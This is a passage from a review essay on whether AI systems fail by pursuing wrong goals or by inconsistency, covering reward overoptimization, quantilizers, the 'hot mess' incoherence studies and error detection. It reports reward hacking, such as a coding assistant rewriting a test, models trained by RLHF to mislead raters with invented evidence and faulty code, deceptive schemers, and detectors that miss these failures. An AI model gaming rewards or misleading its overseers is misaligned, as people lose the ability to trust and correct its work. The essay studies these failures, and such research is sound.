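$d$ also doesn't measure strength the same way for every method, so a limit on $d$ that is safe for one method may be unsafe for another. Reinforcement learning follows a different curve, $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, and moves much further from the original model for a similar improvement. Gao and colleagues add that a small, well-aimed change could substantially alter a model's behaviour without much divergence.

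### How much optimization the data can support

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve is also a good fit for methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgments as the true reward.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the right amount of optimization depends on the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that the average gain over the original model, $\Delta$, satisfies

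$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the divergence the designers allow, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that would suit a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

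The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so a divergence much above $\ln(pM)$ can't help and may do harm. If $p$ is 1, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons roughly doubles the useful divergence, from 6.4 to 12.6, and raises the upper bound on the gain by about 40%.

In their experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled the data, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters chose among up to 8,192 answers. With noiseless labels, the peak true reward closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, which accounted for 97% to 99% of its variation. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences. The theorem sets only a ceiling, so it doesn't predict how far the true reward falls when a developer optimises past the peak.

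### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues, whose Theorem 1 shows how much a proxy must contain before full optimization is safe, also prove a more hopeful result, Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law. It replaces the agent that maximizes its proxy with one that picks a policy at random from a distribution $P$, chosen to maximize

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_P[\text{proxy reward}]-d_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0).$$

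Here $P_0$ spreads its probability evenly over the uninformed policies that do best on average, and $\lambda$ is the optimization pressure. The solution multiplies each policy's probability under $P_0$ by $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is that policy's expected proxy reward, and rescales the results to add up to one. If there are two policies and one's expected proxy reward is one point higher, the agent picks that policy 52.5% of the time when $\lambda=0.1$, 73% when $\lambda=1$ and almost always when $\lambda=10$.

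When $\lambda$ is zero, the agent earns the ignorant baseline, $V_0$. The theorem states that for any amount of information about the designer's preferences, however small, some proxy containing no more than that amount lets the agent do better than $V_0$ at some positive $\lambda$. The theorem requires only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others.

This guarantee is weaker than the name suggests. It applies to a proxy and a pressure that are chosen together, so it gives no assurance about the proxy a designer already has. A proxy that ranked the policies exactly backwards would do harm at any positive pressure. The improvement over $V_0$ could also be tiny.

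The penalty is infinite for any policy that has zero probability under $P_0$, so this agent chooses only from the best uninformed policies, however large $\lambda$ becomes. More pressure can lead to catastrophe only if that set contains the dangerous policies. That holds in the symmetric cases Marklund and colleagues have in mind, where all uninformed policies look equally good in advance.

### Quantilizers

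In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to build the limit into the decision rule. Her example, in the abstract reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), is an agent that has the task of making money on the stock market and doesn't account for whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution of actions, such as a good imitation of a careful human trader's choices. It ranks those actions by their proxy score, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one of them at random, in proportion to its probability under that distribution. A maximizer would take the action with the highest score.

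No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. So if $c$ is any harm that is never negative, $P$ is the trusted distribution and $Q$ is the quantilizer's,

$$\mathbb E_Q[c]\le\frac1q\,\mathbb E_P[c].$$

Suppose a human trader has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing a plan that crashes the market. With $q$ set at 1%, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000, even if that plan is the most profitable, whereas a maximizer that found it would choose it every time. The bound covers every kind of harm, so the designers don't have to foresee particular ones, but they do have to be right that the trusted distribution is safe.

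The drawback is that the quantilizer rarely does anything its human model wouldn't. If a human would try a brilliant strategy once in a billion times, the quantilizer would choose it at most once in ten million. Taylor showed that no other rule gets a higher expected score while respecting the bound for every possible harm, so anyone who insists on that guarantee must accept this limitation. The limitation is serious if, as Marklund and colleagues write, the great promise of superintelligence is to do things humans don't know how to do.

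A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* points out that taking the best of $n$ samples is simpler than quantilizing and almost as good, and that developers already penalize divergence from the original model during training. Best-of-$n$ gives a similar guarantee because it can't make any answer more than $n$ times as likely, but a limit on average divergence gives no such guarantee. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers raises the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to at most one in a thousand, at a divergence of about 5.9. Another policy with the same divergence could raise that probability to about 48% if it diverged from the original model only by making the disaster more likely.

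### Stopping early

Developers can also let the system optimize freely and stop training before the true reward starts to fall. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop, which requires an angle $\theta$ at least as large as the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

Suppose the next step of training makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy's direction. In the worst case, it makes an angle of $\varphi+\theta$ with the true reward's direction. The step can lower the true reward only if this larger angle exceeds 90 degrees, which happens exactly when $\cos\varphi<\sin\theta$. The quantity $\cos\varphi$ is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance, as a share of the most any direction could yield. Training should therefore stop when this share falls below $\sin\theta$, which is 0.5 if $\theta$ is 30 degrees and about 0.17 if $\theta$ is 10 degrees.

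With a correct $\theta$, the rule prevented every fall in the experiments. But it stops training as soon as any possible true reward within that angle of the proxy could fall, and the actual true reward would usually have kept rising. On average, the rule gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, and the loss tended to be smaller when the proxy was accurate. Setting $\theta$ too large only stops training sooner than necessary, while setting it too small can be as bad as having no rule.

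Gao and colleagues found that penalizing divergence during reinforcement learning worked like early stopping. The penalty made the true reward level off sooner and didn't improve the true reward achieved at a given divergence, although they warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

### Who knows the right limit?

All these methods require the designer to know something about the true reward or about which actions are safe, and a designer who knew enough might not need a proxy. This is less of a problem if a few measurements are enough, even if they are hard to obtain. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating $\theta$ from expert judgments, and Gao and colleagues' successful prediction suggests that the results of weak optimization can be used to predict those of stronger optimization.

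On their curve, stopping halfway to the peak still captures three quarters of the peak reward, whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are. In the worked example, that means choosing among 1,400 answers instead of 200 billion. But the merging cars in Pan and colleagues' experiment changed strategy abruptly, and a smooth curve fitted to the smaller networks would not have predicted the change.

Developers also have reasons to optimize further than they should. In about four fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, full optimization never lowered the true reward, so anyone who stopped early in those cases gave up reward for unneeded protection. A company that stopped early would often fall behind a rival that didn't. The proxy's score also keeps climbing after the true reward has peaked, so a developer who watches only the proxy will think the system is still improving.

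### Many weak copies

Limiting each copy of a system doesn't limit what the copies do together. If 1,000 copies each submit their best answer out of 10, and the same proxy picks the winner, the result is the same as picking the best of 10,000 answers. This raises $d$ from 1.18 for each copy to about 2.87 for the group.

Repetition raises the risk even when nobody pools the results. A quantilizer with a one-in-10,000 chance of crashing the market has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 10,000 independent decisions. The human trader would have had about a 1% chance over the same number of decisions, so the quantilizer's guarantee still holds even though a crash is more likely than not.

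The guarantee weakens when harm depends on a combination of decisions. Suppose a disaster takes three steps, each of which a human would take once in a thousand times. The human's chance of taking all three is one in a billion. A quantilizer that applies a $q$ of 1% separately at each step might take each one with a probability of 10%, so its chance of disaster could be as high as one in a thousand. That is a million times the human's chance, or $(1/q)^3$. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to long sequences of decisions. It generalizes a version for repeated games that assumes the harms are independent.

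Copies of one model may together do harm that none would do alone. One trader selling a few shares is harmless, and a trusted distribution based on one trader's behaviour would reflect that. But if 10,000 copies rank their options the same way and sell the same shares at the same moment, they might cause a crash. Human traders would make different mistakes, some of which would cancel out, but copies tend to make the same ones.

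Authority has a similar effect to numbers. With $\lambda=0.1$, the agent in the two-policy example barely leans towards its proxy. But if a government used it to decide a million cases, about 25,000 more of them would favour the proxy than if it had tossed a coin. The bound on a quantilizer's expected harm also grows with the stakes. If a careful human's decisions cause \$10 of expected harm, a $q$ of 1% allows up to \$1,000, and giving the same system control of a fund 10,000 times as large could raise that to \$10 million.

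### Weak failures as warnings

On a more optimistic view, weakly pursued wrong goals are useful because they reveal flaws while the damage is still small. A company whose coding assistant rewrites a test can correct the reward before giving a stronger assistant control of anything important. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can typically patch a reward function to rule out a particular failure once they have identified it.

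Gao and colleagues calculate how much regular correction might help. If developers divide reinforcement learning into $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model on fresh feedback before each one, the final true reward increases by $\beta d\log k$, under some simplifying assumptions. The gain grows with $\beta$, and a larger $\beta$ also means that optimization would otherwise go wrong sooner.

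Marklund and colleagues reply that there are too many possible failures for anyone to list and exclude in advance. Even a fix for a known flaw may not work. In the 2024 work on direct training methods, correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers didn't relieve overoptimization and might have made it worse.

Warnings also tend to come late. Weak pursuit is harmless largely because the proxy and the intended goal still agree, and while they agree there is no failure to see. On Gao and colleagues' curve, answers keep improving until the peak. Someone measuring the true reward could notice it lagging behind the proxy before then, but the lag would look like a minor shortfall in a system that was still improving.

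A strong system may also fail in ways that a weak one can't. Gao and colleagues write that their models were not powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for systems that are.

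## Do capable AI systems fail by pursuing wrong goals or by being inconsistent?

The theorems about proxies describe a system that works towards the same wrong goal at every step. Neth's robot, for example, always gives up beauty to gain happiness. If it traded beauty for happiness one day and happiness for beauty the next, it would leave the world roughly as it was, however skilfully it made each trade. The argument that wrong goals are worse than incompetence therefore depends on capable systems failing consistently, and there is some evidence that they often don't.

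### The hot mess theory

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggested that agents in general become less coherent as they become more intelligent. He pointed out that people are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they pursue inconsistent goals and constantly sabotage themselves. He added that when language models misbehaved, they did something poorly conceived, which might change with slightly different wording or with the random numbers used to generate the answer. They were almost never pursuing some other clear goal.

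To test this, he recruited 14 scientists he knew. Some of them listed 60 animals, well-known people, organizations and machine-learning models. Five people ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, roughly how well a single consistent set of goals explains what something does. Within each group (living creatures, organizations and models), entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

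The raters broadly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may not all have been judging the same thing. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot experiment and suggested that clever animals may seem less coherent only because people understand fewer of their actions. If so, a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but harder to follow, which would undermine the survey.

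### Bias and variance

Alexander Hägele and four colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, replaced these opinions with measurements in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. For a set of questions $q$, error-incoherence is then the share of the total error that comes from variance:

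$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_q \text{variance}(q)}{\sum_q \text{error}(q)}.$$

Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A, and two models each assign a probability to every option. The Brier score measures each model's error by adding up the squared differences between its probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for A and 0 for every other option.

| Model | Answers in repeated runs | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
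|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Always 80% for A and 20% for B | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Erratic | 100% for A in 96 runs out of 100, 100% for B in the other four | 0.0032 | 0.0768 | 0.96 |

Both models have an average error of 0.08. The steady model is wrong by the same amount every time, so all its error is bias. The erratic model's average answer is 96% for A, which is nearly right, so almost all its error is variance.

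The same contrast can arise over a whole test. Suppose one model always gives the same wrong answer to one question out of 25, while another gets each question wrong in 4% of its runs, always choosing the same wrong option for that question. Both are right 96% of the time, but error-incoherence is again 0 for the first model and 0.96 for the second.

Hägele and colleagues report their main multiple-choice results with cross-entropy, another measure of error. If $y$ is the correct answer and $f$ is the model's answer in one run, both written as probabilities, then

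$$\text{bias}^2=d_{\mathrm{KL}}(y\,\|\,\bar f),\qquad \text{variance}=\mathbb E\big[d_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)\big].$$

Here $\bar f$ is an average of the model's answers, calculated from the logarithms of the probabilities. The Brier score gave qualitatively similar results.

For programming tasks, they recorded which automated tests the model's code passed in each run. If the code passes a test in a share $p$ of runs, the error on that test is $1-p$, bias² is $(1-p)^2$ and variance is $p(1-p)$, so error-incoherence for that test is $p$. A test that the code never passes counts entirely as bias, even if the model lacks the skill to pass it, so bias isn't the same as a wrong goal. A CoinRun agent that fell into the first pit on every run would also be perfectly consistent.

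### What the researchers found

The researchers studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark, general knowledge questions from MMLU, software repair tasks from SWE-bench, and questions about matters such as whether the model would accept being switched off. They collected at least 30 samples for each question. On GPQA and MMLU, they also varied the worked examples before the question, so some of the variance reflects sensitivity to the prompt.

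Their most robust finding is that error-incoherence rose with the average length of a model's reasoning about a question. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions the model took. The size of the increase varied between models. On SWE-bench, o3-mini started with the lowest error-incoherence and had the steepest rise, while o4-mini started higher and rose more slowly.

The researchers also asked the safety questions without answer options and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. The answers generally varied more when the reasoning was longer. In one multiple-choice example about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on nearly every sample, though they chose that example because its variance was among the highest.

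Model size had a less regular effect. The researchers grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Results for two other model families were similar, except that Llama3's error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

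A model can improve and become more error-incoherent at the same time. If bias² and variance are both 0.5 in a small model, and a larger one halves bias² but cuts variance by only a quarter, total error falls from 1 to 0.625 while error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Results on the hardest questions roughly followed this pattern, with variance shrinking more slowly than bias as models grew.

Hägele and colleagues saw the same pattern in small networks that they trained themselves, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters. The networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, which the researchers interpret as learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably. But the networks made their predictions without random sampling, so the variance came from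 using different starting points. The program they imitated also always had the right objective, so the experiment doesn't show what a network would do after learning a wrong one.

Combining several attempts (ensembling) made errors more consistent. Averaging $E$ answers from o4-mini divided the variance by about $E$ and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts. If the erratic model in the table averaged 24 answers, its variance would fall from 0.0768 to 0.0032, its error-incoherence to 0.5, and its total error from 0.08 to 0.0064. Averaging would not reduce the steady model's error. It is also less useful for an agent that acts in the world, since the agent usually can't undo its first attempt before making a second.

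### Inconsistent between runs, competent within them

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), by a critic who writes as RobertM, objects that the paper's original name for its measure, "incoherence", invited confusion with the ordinary meaning of the word. An excellent model that rarely made errors would still count as highly incoherent if those errors came almost entirely from variance, and RobertM saw no reason to think such a model wouldn't coherently pursue goals contrary to people's interests. The measure would also rate a broken model as perfectly coherent if it gave the same answer to every question.

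Sohl-Dickstein agreed about the broken model. But he thought high variance and low bias would be much better, because any goal the model hadn't been trained to pursue would be less likely to stay the same across copies or over time. The research team acknowledged that the term had caused confusion, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead. They also said they hadn't studied whether the errors within a single run fit together.

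This is a serious gap for anyone using the result against the argument about wrong goals. Suppose an agent manages a company's accounts properly in 99% of runs and commits a skilful theft in the other 1%. If the researchers scored each run by whether the agent did its job, its error-incoherence would be 0.99. Yet each theft would be a competent pursuit of a wrong goal. It might take hundreds of well-chosen steps, and the score would not reflect them.

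The measure also depends on what counts as an outcome. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably. That would appear as variance if the outcomes were individual moves, even if it helped the player win, but it might not if the outcomes were winnings.

RobertM also complained that the paper practically ignores deceptive schemers, systems that behave well until they can get away with pursuing their own goals. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer would count as bias because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true once a schemer has started to act, but while it was still cooperating it would make only ordinary mistakes, which might be as inconsistent as any other system's.

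The measurements are still somewhat relevant. A reader who defended the paper argued that a system with strong general skills and a fixed wrong goal should usually fail in the same way, since it would know which action served that goal best. A system that picked a new goal at random for each run would have trouble finishing anything that took several runs. Frequent inconsistent errors would therefore be some evidence against a capable system with a stable wrong goal, but even this defender called it extremely weak.

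### Does longer reasoning cause the inconsistency?

Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so the main result might only show that errors are less consistent when questions are hard. Hägele and colleagues tried to separate reasoning length from difficulty by splitting each question's samples at the median reasoning length. The longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence, though both halves were about equally accurate. They found the same on SWE-bench when they compared runs with more and fewer actions.

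Another critic thought this still didn't settle the matter. For many questions, a short chain of plausible reasoning may support only one or two answers, while a long chain can be made to support several. Answers would then vary more across longer samples because of the question, whichever model was answering.

The researchers' test of reasoning budgets is another reason for caution about the idea that longer reasoning itself makes errors inconsistent. If it did, a larger budget should have raised error-incoherence. Instead, when they set the models to allow more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps a model that reasons for unusually long on a question has already gone wrong, while a larger budget gives it more chances to catch mistakes. Hägele and colleagues suspect that better error correction explains the improvement, but they couldn't see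 how the commercial models implement their budgets. They also counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning, as a sign that it was checking itself, but the results were inconclusive.

A further objection is that the main finding is trivial, because models make more mistakes on harder tasks and mistakes are variance. But a mistake counts as variance only if it changes from run to run. On SWE-bench, a task that was too hard for a model would add bias, because the model would fail the same tests every time. The rise in error-incoherence there means that a larger share of the failure on long tasks came from tests the model could pass, but not reliably.

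### Several kinds of failure in one number

Different causes can produce the same inconsistency. One commentator proposed three that would call for different remedies:

- The model reads an important instruction early on, but the instruction loses its influence as the task gets longer. Repeating it just before the decision should help.
- The model never looks for information that would have revealed a danger. Giving it a prompt or a tool for asking should help.
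- The model has the relevant information and still makes the wrong choice, because training left a gap or a conflict in its values. Neither remedy should help much.

The commentator expected lost instructions to cause most of the inconsistency on long tasks, but hadn't run the tests. Only the last of the three causes resembles a wrong goal, and even then the model might resolve the same conflict differently each time.

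Bias can also have causes other than a wrong goal. A model could consistently answer a science question wrongly because of a misconception, or consistently fail a software test because it lacks skill. RobertM similarly argued that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, not an inclination towards a different objective. Larger networks reduced that bias by getting better at the task, which isn't the same as becoming better aligned.

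Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts. The first is the difference between what the model does on average and what its training objective rewards, and the second is the difference between that objective and what the designers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks. They worry that where it isn't negligible, it would come to dominate, because greater capability reduces every other kind of error but can't correct a wrong objective.

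The experiments therefore provide little evidence about flawed rewards like those Pan and colleagues constructed. They are more relevant to cases like CoinRun, where the reward was right but the system learned something else. The attack on Hugging Face shows that capable agents can also fail in similar ways, but those agents read one another's messages, so these were not independent runs of the same task.

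### Predicting how future systems will fail

In the accompanying blog post, the researchers illustrate their forecast of industrial accidents with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

RobertM argued that the experiments couldn't support such forecasts even if all the trends had pointed the same way. He noted that coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most comparisons. Error-incoherence in the Gemma3 family fell with size on four of five groups of MMLU questions and rose slightly on the fifth. Sohl-Dickstein answered that two of the three main settings showed a robust link between intelligence and error-incoherence. But those two were his survey of opinions and the small networks. The third setting, language models, is the most relevant, and its results were mixed. The revised blog post therefore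 describes the relationship as inconsistent.

Sohl-Dickstein relies more on the finding about length, which he considers extremely robust. If smarter models take on longer tasks, their errors should become less consistent even if size itself has no effect. He also thinks that trends measured in small systems predict the behaviour of very capable ones better than thought experiments do, since the error rates of language models have often followed such trends over a wide range of sizes. But trends in how often models make errors may extrapolate better than trends in what those errors consist of, and the paper has a much longer record of error rates to draw on.

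Hägele and colleagues also make the theoretical argument that a language model is a dynamical system, meaning that each step depends on its current state, and that almost no such systems consistently optimize a fixed goal. RobertM replied, with help from a language model, that almost none produce grammatical English either, yet training produces systems that do. Companies are now working hard to build systems that solve difficult problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the comparison with English and said his point was that developers have to work for every such property. In his view, companies are training their systems to make fewer errors, which doesn't particularly push the remaining errors toward either bias or variance.

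The researchers did this work in the summer of 2025 on what were then some of the leading models. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, can work on much longer tasks. A task near an older model's limit might now be routine, and on easy questions error-incoherence tended to fall as models got larger. But people will also give the newer models harder work.

### Rare is not the same as mild

If most failures of capable systems are inconsistent, consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is rarer than the argument's supporters might expect. But even if it caused only one in ten harmful failures, it would cause most of the total harm if those failures were, on average, more than nine times as harmful as the rest. *The Hot Mess of AI* gives some reason to expect that the share is small but doesn't measure it, because bias (consistent error) includes consistent incompetence and variance (inconsistent error)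 can include competent theft. The paper also doesn't estimate how harmful either kind of failure is. Inconsistent failures can be very harmful too, as accidents with erratic machines show.

Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 essay contains an idea about severity that cuts against his own conclusion. He suggested that the capability an agent effectively applies to an objective is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently:

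$$\text{effective capability}\approx\text{total capability}\times\text{coherent fraction}.$$

An agent with a total capability of 100 that uses 90% of it coherently has an effective capability of 90. If its total capability grows to 1,000 and the coherent fraction drops to 30%, its effective capability rises to 300. It has become much more of a hot mess and more than three times as effective. Incoherence cancels out the growth only if the coherent fraction shrinks as fast as total capability rises. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged this possibility and called for experiments to measure effective capability directly. (Error-incoherence can't stand in for the missing fraction, as the erratic model in the table shows: it scores 0.96 and is right 96% of the time.)

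One commenter on the essay proposed replacing "intelligence" with this product in the usual arguments about AI risk, and thought the arguments would still hold. Developers select for the product anyway, since a brilliant system that can't stick to a task is of little use to them. Another reader, in a discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, took the essay to imply that powerful agents can't harm weaker ones that are more coherent. Humans are a counterexample, because they are inconsistent but still control what happens to gorillas. Lauro Langosco, who led the research on CoinRun, suggested in the same discussion that asking how much influence a system has on its environment would be more useful than asking how coherent it is.

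Influence can also turn a small consistent tendency into a large one. The calculation for ensembling applies to any group of copies whose effects add up. Suppose each copy's behaviour varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 and has a bias of 0.1 in the same unwanted direction. For a single copy, bias² is 0.01 and variance is 1, so error-incoherence is about 0.99. If 10,000 copies act independently, their random variations typically add up to about 100, while their biases add up to 1,000, so the group's error-incoherence is only about 0.01.

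## Which kind of failure is easier to notice?

Inconsistent errors give people a chance to find them, because running the system again often produces a different answer. Rerunning a system that makes the same mistake every time doesn't reveal the mistake. This is one reason to believe the argument's fourth premise, that people notice incompetence more easily than the competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

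Another reason is that incompetence is usually easier to notice. An incompetent system scores poorly, gets stuck or produces something obviously broken. A system with a wrong goal can do exactly what its designers wanted in every training case, so the problem doesn't show up in its training scores. When circumstances change, it still acts skillfully, so it can easily seem to be working correctly. Someone watching a CoinRun agent jump over pits and dodge enemies would have to remember to check whether it got the coin.

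### What repeated runs reveal

Suppose a system gives a certain wrong answer in 30% of runs and the right answer in the rest, with each run independent of the others. Five runs agree only if they are all right or all wrong, so the chance that they disagree is

$$1-0.7^5-0.3^5\approx 0.83.$$

A second system gives the same wrong answer every time, so its runs never disagree, however many there are. Checking for disagreement between runs will usually catch the first system but never the second, even though the second is wrong more than three times as often.

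Repeated runs are less likely to reveal rare errors. If an agent steals from a company's accounts in 1% of runs, five runs have only about a 5% chance of including a theft, and it takes about 300 runs to raise that chance to 95%.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned repetition into a practical test. They ask a language model the same question ten times and group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

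$$-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c .$$

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. It is zero when all ten answers agree and about 0.61 when they split seven to three. Given one right and one wrong answer, this score identified the wrong one about 79% of the time, averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 50% for guessing. But Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't address models that are confidently wrong because of what their training rewarded. They think such errors have similar symptoms but different causes, and need separate treatment.

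*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) measured how much harder repeated errors are to detect. It called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. On science questions, semantic entropy distinguished a small Llama model's right answers from its inconsistent errors 88% of the time, but from its self-consistent errors only 46% of the time, which is worse than chance. That drop is partly built into the definition, since the researchers selected these errors for their consistency. The drop from 92% to 79% for a detector trained on the model's internal activity is more informative.

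Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Repeating a question may therefore miss a growing share of errors as models improve. But Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data, so a repeated error needn't indicate a wrong goal.

### Checks that catch a consistent error

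To catch a system that always errs in the same way, someone has to check its results independently or test it where the intended goal and the suspected wrong goal require different actions. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) did both with four coding agents, running each agent five times on each of 50 software repair tasks.

GPT-5 submitted a repair in all 250 runs, but only 44% of its repairs passed the projects' tests. On 19 of the tasks, all five repairs failed, and the five resembled one another far more than repairs for unrelated tasks did. These tasks accounted for 68% of its failed runs. A manager who checked only whether the agent had finished, or whether its attempts looked alike, would have had no reason to worry. The tests exposed the failures, but Mehta points out that companies rarely have a trustworthy test for every repair they need.

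For the other kind of check, Mehta fixed the bug in advance and then gave the agent the original bug report. "Fix the bug" and "submit a repair" normally lead to the same behaviour, but here an agent whose goal is to fix the bug should leave the code alone. Each of the four models edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of runs. Like moving the coin in CoinRun, this test reveals a tendency that doesn't show up in ordinary tasks, and it works only because somebody thought of the right thing to change.

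A second model can also serve as a check if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which one Qwen model made self-consistent errors, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. But the overlap Mehta reports between GPT-5 and Llama 4 implies that, of the 19 tasks GPT-5 failed all five times, Llama 4 also failed about 17 all five times, although the two models may have submitted different wrong repairs. He thinks that the obvious reading of some bug reports suggests the wrong fix, which would mislead many models.

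### Silent incompetence

GPT-5's repeated failures look more like incompetence than pursuit of a wrong goal, because Mehta attributes them to misreading the bug. They are one of many counterexamples to the claim that incompetence is easy to see.

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B was much more likely to overestimate its abilities than to underestimate them. On 20% of the questions, it gave an answer even though it usually got the question wrong. On only 3.4%, it refused to answer even though it could usually get the question right.

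Newer agents also overlook their own mistakes. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents add features to a program in stages. After a failed stage, they missed the earlier error 94.9% of the time. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. The agents' own tests were little help, because passing them barely predicted success on the hidden tests, and agents usually dismissed the tests they failed. Claude Opus 5.5 spent about 15% of its tool calls on testing, whether or not the previous stage had failed.

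Mistakes like these can have serious consequences in code that is supposed to be secure. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 records of agents repairing code and confirmed 170 silent failures. Neither tests nor review by a language model was enough to catch them.

*AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-generated code, describes how such failures stay hidden. The code catches an error and carries on, or returns a value that implies success when it should stop. Human programmers don't make these mistakes as often or in the same form, so ordinary code review isn't set up to find them. *AIRA* connects some of these mistakes to feedback that favours visible success. If that is right, incompetence is sometimes hard to notice because training rewarded the proxy of looking finished, which makes the two kinds of failure harder to separate than the premise suggests.

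### Convincing people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training can make incompetence harder for people to see. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The researchers applied it to two 7-billion-parameter models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. They then gave people three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program.

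The models' work barely became more correct, but people's approval of it rose by 6 to 9 percentage points for the answers and 14 points for the programs. In one version of the question-answering experiment, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The question-answering model learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model learned to write faulty programs that still passed the simple tests people tended to try.

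The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as a case where the designers specified the wrong goal. The models were also incompetent, since they often couldn't produce a correct answer or program. Training on a proxy for correctness taught them to make this less visible, so the experiment is evidence that both kinds of failure can be hard to notice.

The study by Wen and colleagues also counts against Christiano's hope that researchers might catch competent failures by looking inside a network. The detector they tried had almost perfectly identified models deliberately trained to write flawed programs under certain conditions, but it did no better than chance on their own models. They tried only one such method, and others might work.

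More recent studies suggest that people's ability to spot errors depends on what they are shown. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates answers to difficult problems from an engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and the participants generally couldn't solve the problems themselves. The last column here is derived from the paper's accuracy rates.

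| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 61% | 53% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people more likely to accept answers, whether or not the answers are correct. The evidence for this is much stronger for correct answers than for wrong ones. Each condition had only 25 people, who judged four wrong answers each, so differences of a few points in the last column could easily be due to chance. But in every condition, people who couldn't check the work accepted roughly half of the wrong answers.

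People can still catch some of an AI system's mistakes. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were much more likely to follow a system's advice when it was correct than when it was wrong. Some compared the system's explanations with the evidence, and one reported spotting errors in its logic that way.

### The ruler and the tumour

Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* objects that a wrong goal often causes poor performance, which discourages deployment. Her example is the classifier that relied on rulers to identify cancer. It would be unreliable on more varied photographs, and this would look like ordinary incompetence to its developers.

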